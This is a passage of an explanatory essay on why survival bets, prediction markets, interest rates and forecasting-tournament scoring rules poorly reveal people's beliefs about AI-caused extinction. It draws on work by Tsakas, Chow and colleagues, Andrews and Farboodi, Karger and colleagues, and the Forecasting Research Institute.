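An heirs clause only partly solves the problem if the pessimist values his heirs' money less than his own. For a 70-year-old on Caplan's 2017 terms, with r at 2%, the break-even probability is 16% without the clause. With it, the break-even probability is 35% if he values his heirs' money as much as his own, 27% if he values it half as much, and still 16% if he doesn't value it at all. Someone with no heirs is in much the same position as someone who doesn't care about them, unless they want to leave money to a charity.

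The optimist also gains little from the clause if the pessimist's estate is empty, which is more likely if the pessimist has followed the logic of the bet and spent more in the meantime.

### The optimist's side

The optimist may also have a λ other than 1, so both acceptances and refusals can mislead.

Staying alive matters far more to Caplan than the $100 he stands to gain from his bet with Yudkowsky, but this doesn't by itself distort the bet's terms. His survival doesn't depend on whether he bets, so it contributes the same amount to his welfare either way. Tsakas makes the general point that adding a fixed amount of welfare to one outcome doesn't change the belief we would infer from a person's choices, and that only a change in the value of an extra dollar does.

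Survival could easily change that. An optimist who expects AI to make everyone rich may have little use for Grilo's €20,000 in 2028. If their λ is 0.6, they should refuse to take Grilo's side even if they think extinction is impossible. An optimist who fears unemployment may have a λ of 1.5, and should then take Grilo's side if they put the risk below 60%.

For the second optimist, the bet works like an annuity. A person who buys an annuity pays an insurer now and gets an income for as long as they live. They may buy it because they're afraid of reaching 100 without enough money, even if they don't expect to live that long. In the same way, a person could lend to a pessimist because they worry about being poor if the world survives.

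*[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* relays a similar warning from the economics blogger Noah Smith that a bet doesn't reveal a person's beliefs if it hedges a risk in their portfolio. To infer the optimist's beliefs from a survival bet, we would have to know what else they own and how those assets would do if AI went well.

A reader of Grilo's announcement pointed out that the bet also gives the optimist a financial reason to want AI slowed down, but thought the effect was probably small. The money must add very little incentive for anyone who already wants to stay alive.

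### Can we pay people in a way that avoids the problem?

Economists have proposed several ways to measure beliefs when money is worth more in some outcomes than in others. Tsakas reviews a method by Edi Karni that comes closer to the true belief as the payments grow without limit, which would require either enormous payments or hypothetical ones. A method by Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni measures hidden financial stakes and then corrects for them. It might help with a researcher who owns AI shares, but it can't correct for a fear of death. A method by Jay Lu infers beliefs from many independent choices, but human extinction would be a single event.

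Tsakas's own method is to ask about something related to the event instead. Suppose the paralyzed husband joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The researchers don't tell his wife which he got. They pay her for accurate estimates of how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is that he got it if he stays paralyzed.

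Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he got, so money is worth the same to her either way and she can answer each question honestly. Suppose she says 80% and 40%. If s is her probability that he recovers, her answers must average out to the known 50%:

0.8s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.5.

So s is 25%. She thinks that if he recovers, there is a 20% chance he got the placebo, so the probability that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 5%. Since half of all patients get the placebo, she must think his chance of recovery without the drug is 10%.

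This ingenious solution could work for a disaster that left people alive to collect, if someone found a proxy event that has a known probability and is related to the disaster, but that nobody cares about for its own sake. The method fails for extinction because one of the two questions would begin "If humanity dies out", and nobody could pay for an accurate answer to it. The answer to the other question gives only one equation with two unknowns.

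Robin Hanson has proposed a lottery insurance game that forecasters play against each other before they have any information about the event. If they reach an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing their own strategy, they will afterward treat lottery tickets as if a win were worth the same to them in every outcome. They will also act as if they had all started from the same known probability. A scoring rule that pays in tickets can then reveal how far each forecaster's information should move that probability.

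Hanson's game is meant to recover the information that forecasters have, which may be all that someone who wants a good forecast needs. It is less useful for finding out what AI researchers personally believe. The game has to start before the players have their information, and AI researchers already have a lot of information and strong opinions about AI. Much of their disagreement may also come from the different probabilities they started with, which the game replaces with a common set. And if a catastrophe kills the researchers, insurance can't make a lottery prize valuable to them.

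Bettors could also stake something other than money. Kokotajlo's proposed trade of working hours would avoid some of the effects of wealth, since becoming ten times richer doesn't give anyone more hours in a day. But the hours that the pessimist owes may be worthless to the optimist whether AI goes well or badly. If it goes well, AI may do most work better than people can, and if it goes badly, nobody will work the hours owed.

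Public predictions of doom have a similar problem. They are a kind of survival bet, because the person who makes one gets attention now and loses credibility later if the world survives. People who expect the end soon have less reason to protect their future reputation. We also can't calculate a break-even probability, because nobody knows how much later embarrassment the attention is worth.

Donations look more promising, because a large charity can still use money after the bettor dies, and its need for money doesn't depend on how rich the bettor becomes. Grilo's side of the bet has this advantage. But the pessimist minds repaying the debt less if they also value the optimist's charity. Colbourn said he very much approved of Grilo's concern for animals, although he would have gone ahead whatever Grilo planned to do with the money. If he thought a euro for animal welfare did 40% as much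 good as a euro he kept, repaying €20,000 would feel like losing €12,000. This has the same effect as a λ of 0.6 and again brings the break-even probability to about zero.

A cause that both sides value therefore makes a bet easier to arrange but less informative. We would learn more if each side cared only about its own charity, and if neither charity could affect the risk or needed the money more urgently in some years than in others. PauseAI clearly does not meet these conditions.

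### Asking the bettor

We could also ask bettors what λ is. Baccelli argues in his 2015 paper that any complete solution to the identification problem has to go beyond people's actual choices. He discusses an approach by Karni and David Schmeidler that adds hypothetical preferences.

For a survival bet, we could ask the pessimist to imagine that the chance of catastrophe by the deadline is 30%, and ask for the largest sum they would promise to repay in return for €10,000. Suppose Colbourn had answered €24,400. On Grilo's dates, with r at 5%, that would imply a λ of 0.7. We could then put this λ into the formula and conclude from his acceptance of Grilo's actual terms that he thought the chance of extinction was above 15%.

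Asking such a question would be much better than assuming that λ is 1, and it would be easy to include in future bets. But the pessimist has no money at stake in the hypothetical answer and can exaggerate it freely. If Colbourn had said €17,100, λ would have been 1 and the same bet would have implied a probability above 40%. The probability we infer from the bet would then depend on an unpaid survey answer, the kind of evidence the bet was supposed to replace.

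## Do markets do better than private bets?

The terms of a private bet depend on two people's finances, motives and trust in each other. In a market, many people trade the same contract, and anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it, so prediction market prices often work as rough probabilities. They work badly for extinction because people who bet on it can never collect.

### What is a "yes" share on extinction worth?

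On Manifold, a prediction market, people bet in a play currency called mana, which they can't exchange for cash. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if an event happens, and a "no" share pays 1 mana if it doesn't. If "yes" costs 0.75 mana, Manifold displays a probability of 75%.

A "yes" share on that question, like any bet on human extinction that pays out afterward, can never pay its holder. Traders who care only about profit and hold their shares to the end should pay nothing for one, even in a real-money market.

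Buying a "no" share on extinction is the optimist's side of a survival bet. If a "yes" share costs 0.05, the optimist pays 0.95 now and gets back 1 if humans survive, so R is about 1.05. In a survival bet, the pessimist would receive the 0.95 immediately. On a prediction market, the pessimist also pays, and the platform holds both stakes until the outcome is known, so the pessimist gets no money to spend before the catastrophe.

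Profit-seeking traders should therefore push the price of "yes" toward zero, but they may stop early because they have to wait for their money. Suppose a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere. In early December 2026, a "no" share that pays 1 at the start of 2030 is worth about 0.86 to them, even if they are sure it will pay. So a "yes" price of 14% could persist even if nobody thought extinction was possible. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that this wait raises low prices on all sorts of questions, and gives the example of a 3% chance that Jesus will return in 2026.

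People also buy "yes" to express an opinion, or because they hope to sell at a higher price. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, which lists such markets, called them "mana-weighted polls". *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* also says that the prices are not very informative, and adds that "no" buyers can usually earn more elsewhere.

The prices also barely change with the deadline. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison from about early 2025, found prices of 12% to 13% for AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. Taken literally, they imply almost no risk between 2060 and 2150. In the first half of 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed a question about 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders.

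A question's wording can give "yes" buyers a small chance of being paid after all. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* counts only biological humans, so if everyone uploaded their minds to computers, "yes" would win and the uploads could collect. One commenter on that market noted that "yes" was priced lower than on a question about extinction by AI alone, and attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a narrow event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

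### A question designed to be cancelled

Yudkowsky tried to solve the payment problem with a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market is due to be cancelled in 2027, and traders are supposed to bet on how the price will move before then. Someone who buys "yes" at 13% and sells at 20% makes a profit before any catastrophe happens.

Manifold's general rules weaken this incentive. When the platform cancels a question, it returns everyone's stakes and takes back any profit from shares sold early. The table compares Yudkowsky's question with an ordinary one under these rules.

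| What the trader does | Ordinary question | Question cancelled in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds "yes" to the end | Loses the stake, or is dead | Gets the stake back |
| Holds "no" to the end | Wins if humans survive | Gets the stake back |
| Buys "yes" and sells at a higher price | Keeps the profit | Can use the profit until the cancellation, then loses it |

A successful trader on Yudkowsky's question therefore gets little more than a loan of mana. Manifold also tells people not to create questions that rely on cancellation, because only its staff and moderators can cancel them.

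Even if traders could keep their profits, nothing would tie the price to the probability of extinction. Someone who buys on the last day gets their money back whatever price they pay. A trader the day before has to guess what that person will pay, and so on back to the first day. The price could reflect honest opinions only if traders expected other traders to be honest.

Manifold user Martin Randall runs an ordinary question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Around early 2025, its price was 5%, compared with 13% for Yudkowsky's. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests that part of the gap may exist because "no" buyers can win only on the ordinary question, which pushes its price down. But people who share Yudkowsky's fears may also be more likely to find his question, so we can't treat the gap as a measure of the distortion.

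Profit doesn't fully explain the 5% price either. A "no" share bought at 0.95 about five years before the deadline earns only 1% a year. Traders who accept such a low return may want to disagree with the pessimists, or they may be betting with borrowed mana.

### Betting with borrowed mana

Manifold lends traders mana against the shares they own, and traders repay it when they sell or the question closes. Anyone can claim free loans each day, worth 1% to 3% of their positions. Paying subscribers can also take out margin loans at 0.03% interest a day, or about 11.6% a year. Loans on any one question can't exceed 5% of a user's net worth.

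The platform introduced the margin loans in January 2026, along with 5% annual interest on traders' positions. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) reports that the platform soon stopped paying this interest, partly because users were creating fake questions to collect it.

Free loans reduce what traders lose by waiting for a payout, but they don't help much with short bets. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* considers a fair bet of 100 mana on a coin flip that pays out after a week. A trader who values mana 1% less for each day of delay loses the equivalent of 6.8 mana by waiting. Borrowing back 1% of the remaining stake each day only reduces this loss to 6.6 mana.

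Loans matter much more for a question about 2030. At the same rate, a trader would get back about 97% of the stake within a year if they stayed below the platform's limits. Betting against extinction would then cost them almost nothing, which helps explain the low price on Randall's question.

Loans also give pessimists something like a survival bet. Those who think the world will end before 2030 can borrow mana against bets on later events and expect never to repay it. But they can use the mana only on Manifold, mostly for more bets, whereas Colbourn could give Grilo's €10,000 to PauseAI.

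### Interest rates as a survival bet

The bond market avoids this problem because it uses real money. Someone who buys an inflation-linked government bond pays now and gets back a larger sum later, if humanity survives. The buyer is taking the optimist's side of a survival bet, and the government takes the pessimist's side without having any view on AI.

Suppose savers would accept 2% a year if they were sure to survive. If they think there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, they will lend $100 only for a promise of $102/0.95, or $107.37, because for anything less they would rather spend the money now. The extinction risk raises the interest rate from 2% to 7.4%.

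Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use a standard equation from economics, the Ramsey rule, to relate long-term interest rates to AI. They count the risk of death as part of impatience. If we write it separately, the rule is approximately

real interest rate = ρ + σg + δ.

Here ρ is impatience, σ is how much people want to keep their spending steady over time, g is the expected growth rate, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now.

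More exactly, a yearly risk of δ adds −ln(1 − δ) to the rate. The table shows the result for some of the estimates in earlier sections, assuming that every saver holds the same view and that the outcome would make savings worthless.

| Estimate | Equivalent yearly risk | Percentage points added to interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% within 100 years (median AI researcher, 2023) | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 25% before 2100 (median AI safety leader, 2026) | 0.4% | 0.4 |
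| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1% | 1.1 |
| 50% by the end of 2027 (Colbourn, 2024) | 17% | 19 |

If most savers agreed with Colbourn, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. But the median researcher's estimate would raise rates by only a twentieth of a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from their ordinary changes. Even Hubinger's 10% would be hard to detect. In 2022 alone, the 30-year real rate in the United States rose from below zero in March to 1.6% at the end of the year.

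### Long timelines or mistaken markets?

Chow and colleagues argued that real interest rates as low as those of 2022 were incompatible with a high chance of transformative AI within 30 to 50 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%, and in 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%.

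They suggested that if investors are well informed, transformative AI is probably further away than many AI researchers think. If investors are wrong, people who know better can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that such a mistake would let traders make at least $1 trillion in the market for US government bonds alone.

The low rates are stronger evidence against an early AI boom than against extinction. If savers had needed no compensation for impatience or growth, the whole 1.6% that the US paid at the end of 2022 could have been compensation for the risk of extinction, which would imply a 38% chance of extinction within 30 years. But with 3% for ordinary growth, as in Chow and colleagues' example, the formula predicts a rate above 1.6% even with no extinction risk. We can't choose between these conclusions without knowing ρ and σ far more precisely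 than anyone does.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have better evidence on growth than on extinction. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The British data, which start earliest, in 1985, cover fewer than two separate 20-year periods. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) added inflation forecasts from 89 countries over 30 years and reached similar results.

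They found almost no direct evidence on extinction, so they relied mainly on studies of people whose own life expectancy had changed. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This doesn't show that they spent more on themselves. A degree is worth less to someone with a shorter career, and they could have saved the tuition for their families, which people expecting human extinction would have no reason to do.

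### How bond yields moved when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied changes in interest rates instead of their level. They looked at US government bond yields around major model releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. If new models made investors expect faster growth or fear extinction, yields should have risen.

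Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points between 15 trading days before a release and 15 trading days after it, across 15 release dates. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. For 30-year bonds, about 2.5% of the repetitions produced a change at least as large. With a window of five days on each side, the result was not statistically significant.

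Their model also assigns a yearly probability to "doom" or "bliss", where "bliss" means growth so fast that nobody lacks anything. Both have the same effect on bond prices, because people have no use for savings if they are dead or already have everything they want. In this model, the average release lowered the combined yearly probability of doom and bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, lowered expected growth, or did some of both.

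The first explanation is hard to believe as a lasting effect. Fifteen such falls would add up to two percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2%, unless their fears or hopes grew again between releases. Three of the releases also came close together, between November 3 and December 6, 2023, so a drop in yields in the second half of November would have counted in all three windows. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results using medians, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

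### Could rates stay low if savers were afraid?

Fear of AI can also lower interest rates. People who expect a disaster they might survive, such as losing their job or the deaths of a tenth of humanity, have a reason to save more. If savers feared both this kind of disaster and extinction, the two effects could cancel out, and rates would look normal.

Workers may also save as much as they can before AI arrives, because if it replaces most of them, income will go mainly to those who own companies, land or computers. Their saving would push interest rates down, but borrowing to buy shares in AI companies would push rates up. We can't tell in advance which effect would be larger.

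Another objection is that people plan only for futures in which they survive. A card player who can win only by drawing an ace plays as if the next card will be an ace. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of doom may ignore it when making financial plans, because those plans matter only if doom doesn't come. This is a mistake if spending more now would make them happier, but it may be a small one.

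One reader of Chow and colleagues' post gave the example of Alice, who has $5 million and plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years. She then learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. With logarithmic utility and no interest, she should spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year afterward if she survives. The new plan improves her expected welfare only as much as spending 3% more every year under the old one, a gain too small to make many people rearrange their lives.

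If everyone in Alice's position followed the better plan, they would spend 82% more for five years, and interest rates would rise sharply. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most savers aren't acting on a belief like Alice's, but weaker evidence that they don't hold it.

Prices of other assets might help a little. Andrews and Farboodi note that comparing risky assets with bonds could distinguish changes in expected growth from changes in the probability of doom or bliss. But this comparison couldn't distinguish doom from bliss, which is the difference we care about most.

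### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict AI doom to bet on it in the financial markets, for instance by selling shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. If pessimists know something that other investors don't, they should be able to profit from it.

Pessimists can reply that short sellers profit only if the price falls while they are alive. If AI kills everyone without warning, share prices may be at a record high the day before. Shares may even rise because AI is becoming more powerful, so a pessimist who correctly predicts a catastrophe could go bankrupt before it happens. Chow and colleagues also consider shares a poor guide, since hopes for safe AI and fears of unsafe AI can push prices in opposite directions.

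Betting on higher interest rates is a better way to meet the challenge, because both hopes and fears about AI should raise them. If the yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, its price falls by about 25%, and someone who has sold it short can take the profit immediately. A pessimist can therefore profit when other investors become more worried, even if the world doesn't end.

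That makes it a bet on other people's opinions, like a trade on Yudkowsky's question. It can also pay for unrelated reasons, so a profit wouldn't show that a pessimist was right about AI. A pessimist who sold such a bond short in March 2022 would have seen its price fall by more than a third by the end of the year, while central banks raised rates to fight inflation.

Cowen's challenge is hardest to answer for pessimists who expect years of increasingly obvious danger. They should expect other investors to notice in time and be able to say roughly when. Those who expect a sudden takeover by an AI that has hidden its intentions have no such trade to make, so we can learn little from their failure to bet about how worried they are.

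### Whose belief is in the price?

Even a market without any of these problems would not reveal what a particular researcher believes. Suppose everyone betting on an ordinary event has logarithmic utility and no other stake in the outcome. The price then settles at the average of their probabilities, weighted by how much money each has. If AI researchers have 1% of the money and put the probability at 50%, while everyone else puts it at 1%, the price will be about 1.5%, the same as if everyone put it at 1.5%.

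The weighting is even more lopsided in the bond market, where the other traders include pension funds, banks and governments. AI researchers own so little of the world's wealth that they could all expect extinction within a decade without visibly affecting interest rates.

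## Can forecasters be rewarded before the outcome is known?

Someone who wants a particular researcher's forecast rather than a market average can score it against other people's forecasts and pay as soon as everyone has answered. But this rewards people for guessing what others will say, so it produces honest forecasts only if each person's best guess about the others' forecasts is also their best guess about the truth.

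### Scoring against the average forecast

The simplest method is to reward people whose answers match. Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they gave it the same label. This was a cheap way to label a lot of pictures, but it discouraged players from showing special knowledge. Someone who recognized an Iberian lynx would do better to type "lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species.

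Two forecasters rarely give the same probability, so a later version, called proxy scoring, compares each forecast with the average of the others. Suppose four people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, an average of 15%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that average, a fifth person loses 0.0025 for reporting 10% and 0.0625 for reporting 40%.

The average forecast stands in for the unknown outcome because it is usually more accurate than a typical individual one. Someone with no special information may trust the average more than their own judgment, and can report their best estimate.

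Suppose the fifth person is Dana, who works at an AI company and has seen secret test results that raise her estimate to 40%. She expects the others to average 15%. Under proxy scoring, she expects to lose 0.0625 if she reports 40% and nothing if she reports 15%, so she does better by hiding what she knows. She would do better by revealing it under Brier's rule, which scores forecasts against the outcome, because her expected penalty would be 0.24 for reporting 40% and 0.30 for reporting 15%.

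Forecasters can do well by copying other people even when forecasts are scored against real outcomes. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines websites that rank forecasters by how much they beat the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 10% and 50%, and a newcomer copies their average of 30%. If the event happens, the newcomer's penalty is 0.49, while the others average 0.53. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.13. The newcomer beats the crowd either way without knowing anything about the question.

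Sempere and Lawsen say that one of them was among the top 50 forecasters on the website Metaculus. He thought that someone who always copied the median forecast there could reach the top 100 within a few months. If many people do this, a crowd forecast of extinction that seems to combine hundreds of judgments may depend on the few people who thought about the question. Sempere and Lawsen add that competition discourages people from sharing information, because their rivals can use it.

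### Two teams that predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. Suppose one team forecasts 1%, 3% and 8%, the other forecasts 2%, 5% and 20%, and each person loses the square of their distance from the other team's median. The first team is scored against 5%, so its members lose 0.0016, 0.0004 and 0.0009. The second team is scored against 3%, so the person who said 20% loses 0.0289, far more than anyone else.

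The forecasters could all avoid work by settling on the same easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

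But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, they have to do it too. This assumes that everyone who does the research expects the others to reach the same answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking to each other, as long as they expect everyone else to aim for accuracy.

That assumption is doubtful for AI. Yampolskiy and LeCun have both thought about the subject for years and still disagree almost completely. Forecasters who can't predict what someone else will conclude from careful research may find it safer to give a famous survey result, such as 5%.

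Many forecasters also care about being right. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, each person reports a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. If Dana cares equally about accuracy and the prize, she will report 27.5%, halfway between her own estimate of 40% and the 15% she expects from others. If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she will report 17.5%. A larger prize would make her work harder but also move her report further from what she believes.

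The model avoids this conflict by assuming that people start with no shared opinion and that everyone's evidence is unbiased. Each person's best estimate of the truth is then also their best guess about the average. Dana's situation is different because she knows the others haven't seen her evidence.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is a 0.5% chance that the whole team will miss it. But if each has a 0.1% chance, as might be true of secret test results, the team will miss it 95% of the time. Even if someone finds it, they have to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

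Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number in advance. Organizers can make this harder by hiding who is on which team, using more than two teams, or comparing each forecast with a randomly chosen person's. These precautions may not work well in AI safety, where many researchers know each other and can guess what their colleagues will say.

### Does reciprocal scoring make people more accurate?

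Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions with answers due by the end of the month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people, recruited online, to three groups. One group competed for prizes by trying to predict the outcomes accurately. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. The control group had no reason to be accurate, because its prizes went to people chosen at random.

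The table shows the median error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean error. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy. The main measure uses each person's middle estimate, and the second also uses their estimates of how high or low the answer might be.

| Group | People | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
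| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both kinds of scoring made people more accurate than the control group. On the main measure, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). On the second measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03). The two scoring groups spent about the same time on the survey and consulted about as many sources.

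The panel in the trial was a separate group of 17 superforecasters, so the trial didn't test two teams predicting each other. Lehmann points out that participants may have tried to work out the truth because they assumed these experts would be close to it. The superforecasters were also competing for a prize for predicting the outcomes accurately, which nobody could award in a study of extinction.

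The questions were also unusually suitable for reciprocal scoring, because anyone could look up the current price of oil, and people who did would give similar forecasts for a date less than four weeks away. People forecasting human extinction have no comparable figure to start from.

A second study did use two teams, each with a dozen forecasters with strong records. The teams estimated how 13 American policies, or packages of policies, would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their conclusions were similar, and Karger and colleagues thought the teams' recommendations held up well in hindsight. But nobody could observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so there was no direct way to score the estimates.

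Lehmann also reports a study by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events, which are closer to the problem of AI catastrophe. Proxy scoring improved accuracy over simply asking people, and did about as well as Brier's rule. In a 2018 study of Australian box office revenues, people who were supposed to match the median forecast beat random guessing, but did much worse than on other questions scored against real outcomes. The other questions may have been easier, so we can't tell how much the scoring method mattered.

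### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004, the behavioral economist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that can reward minority opinions, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. If 30% of people say "yes" and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who said "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. Those who said "no" earn ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A second payment rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

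Honest answers earn more because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose we ask many researchers whether they put the chance of AI catastrophe above 10%, and call those who do "worried". They all start out thinking the share of worried researchers is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. A worried researcher should treat her own worry as a sign that worry is common. She then thinks there is a 75% chance that the share is 60%, and predicts that half of all researchers will say "yes". By the same reasoning, an unworried researcher predicts that a third will.

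If the true share is 60%, the average prediction will be about 43%, so "yes" will be more common than people predicted. If it is 20%, the average prediction will be about 36%, so "no" will be more common than predicted. The table shows what each researcher expects to earn if everyone else answers honestly.

| Researcher | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.11 | −0.19 |
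| Unworried | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by answering honestly. But Dana learns nothing about what other researchers think from her secret test results. If she was unworried before she saw them, she still expects "no" to be surprisingly common, so she does best by saying "no" even though she is now worried.

The method also stops working if everyone already knows how common each opinion is. If a survey has shown that 30% of researchers are worried, they will all predict 30%, and both "worried" and "not worried" will earn ln(1), or zero. Researchers have now read so many surveys about AI catastrophe that the reward for an honest answer may be very small.

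Groups can manipulate this method too. Friends who all plan to say "yes" can raise their combined pay by predicting fewer "yes" answers than they expect, because this makes their answer look more surprising.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. But most people can't see from the formula why it rewards honesty, so they have to trust whoever explains it to them. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concludes that he can't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The evidence is sparse and weak, largely because the methods are too complicated to explain to participants. He suggests testing simpler ones.

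### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to reward forecasts of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

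1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers combined each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and could revise again.
4. Each combined group saw another group's forecasts and arguments, and its members could make final changes.

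The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For later dates, they used a modified form of reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and their reciprocal scores depended on these predictions.

Dana could therefore have reported 40% as her own forecast and 15% as her prediction of the others' forecasts without losing anything. But her score wouldn't have depended on whether the 40% was accurate. The organizers also paid for persuasive explanations, which gave people a reason to think about the question, but they didn't directly reward the accuracy of anyone's own long-term forecast.

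The accuracy prizes for 2030 forecasts would be worthless after extinction, which gave participants a reason to report zero. The superforecasters' median was one in a million, but we can't tell whether the prizes affected it.

The table gives the median forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for AI. A catastrophe meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any outcome in which AI reduced the population below 5,000.

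| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The relative gap was widest for extinction by 2030, where the AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters'. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%.

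Participants also forecast catastrophe and extinction from all causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the experts' medians for 2100 were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

Four months of discussion did not noticeably bring the two sides closer. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views.

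The format may also have made persuasion difficult. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant said that his team had about a dozen mostly anonymous people, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own arguments. Another said he had never changed his mind in such an online comment thread and had wanted to hold calls instead. One reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

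The experts weren't a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so other AI experts might have given lower estimates.

This disagreement is a serious problem for reciprocal scoring. If an organizer pays researchers to match the superforecasters, the researchers should put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If the organizer pays them to match the tournament's AI experts, they should say 3%. The best answer changes by a factor of about eight, even if the researchers' own beliefs stay the same.

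### Are the best predictors of other people right about AI?

We could try to choose between the groups by looking at who best predicted other people's forecasts. In the tournament, those people tended to be less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%.

The superforecasters were better overall than the experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. As the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges, superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which could explain their advantage.

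Worried people may also have scored badly because they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues found that those most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-term forecasts. Participants who made this mistake could still be right about AI.

There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts also make better short-term forecasts, but we don't know whether this holds for forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

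### When you can be right early but wrong only late

Someone who predicts that an event will happen can be proved right long before the deadline. If the question is whether AI will cause a major disaster by the end of 2050, a disaster in 2028 would settle it immediately. Someone who predicts no disaster has to wait until the end of 2050 to be proved right.

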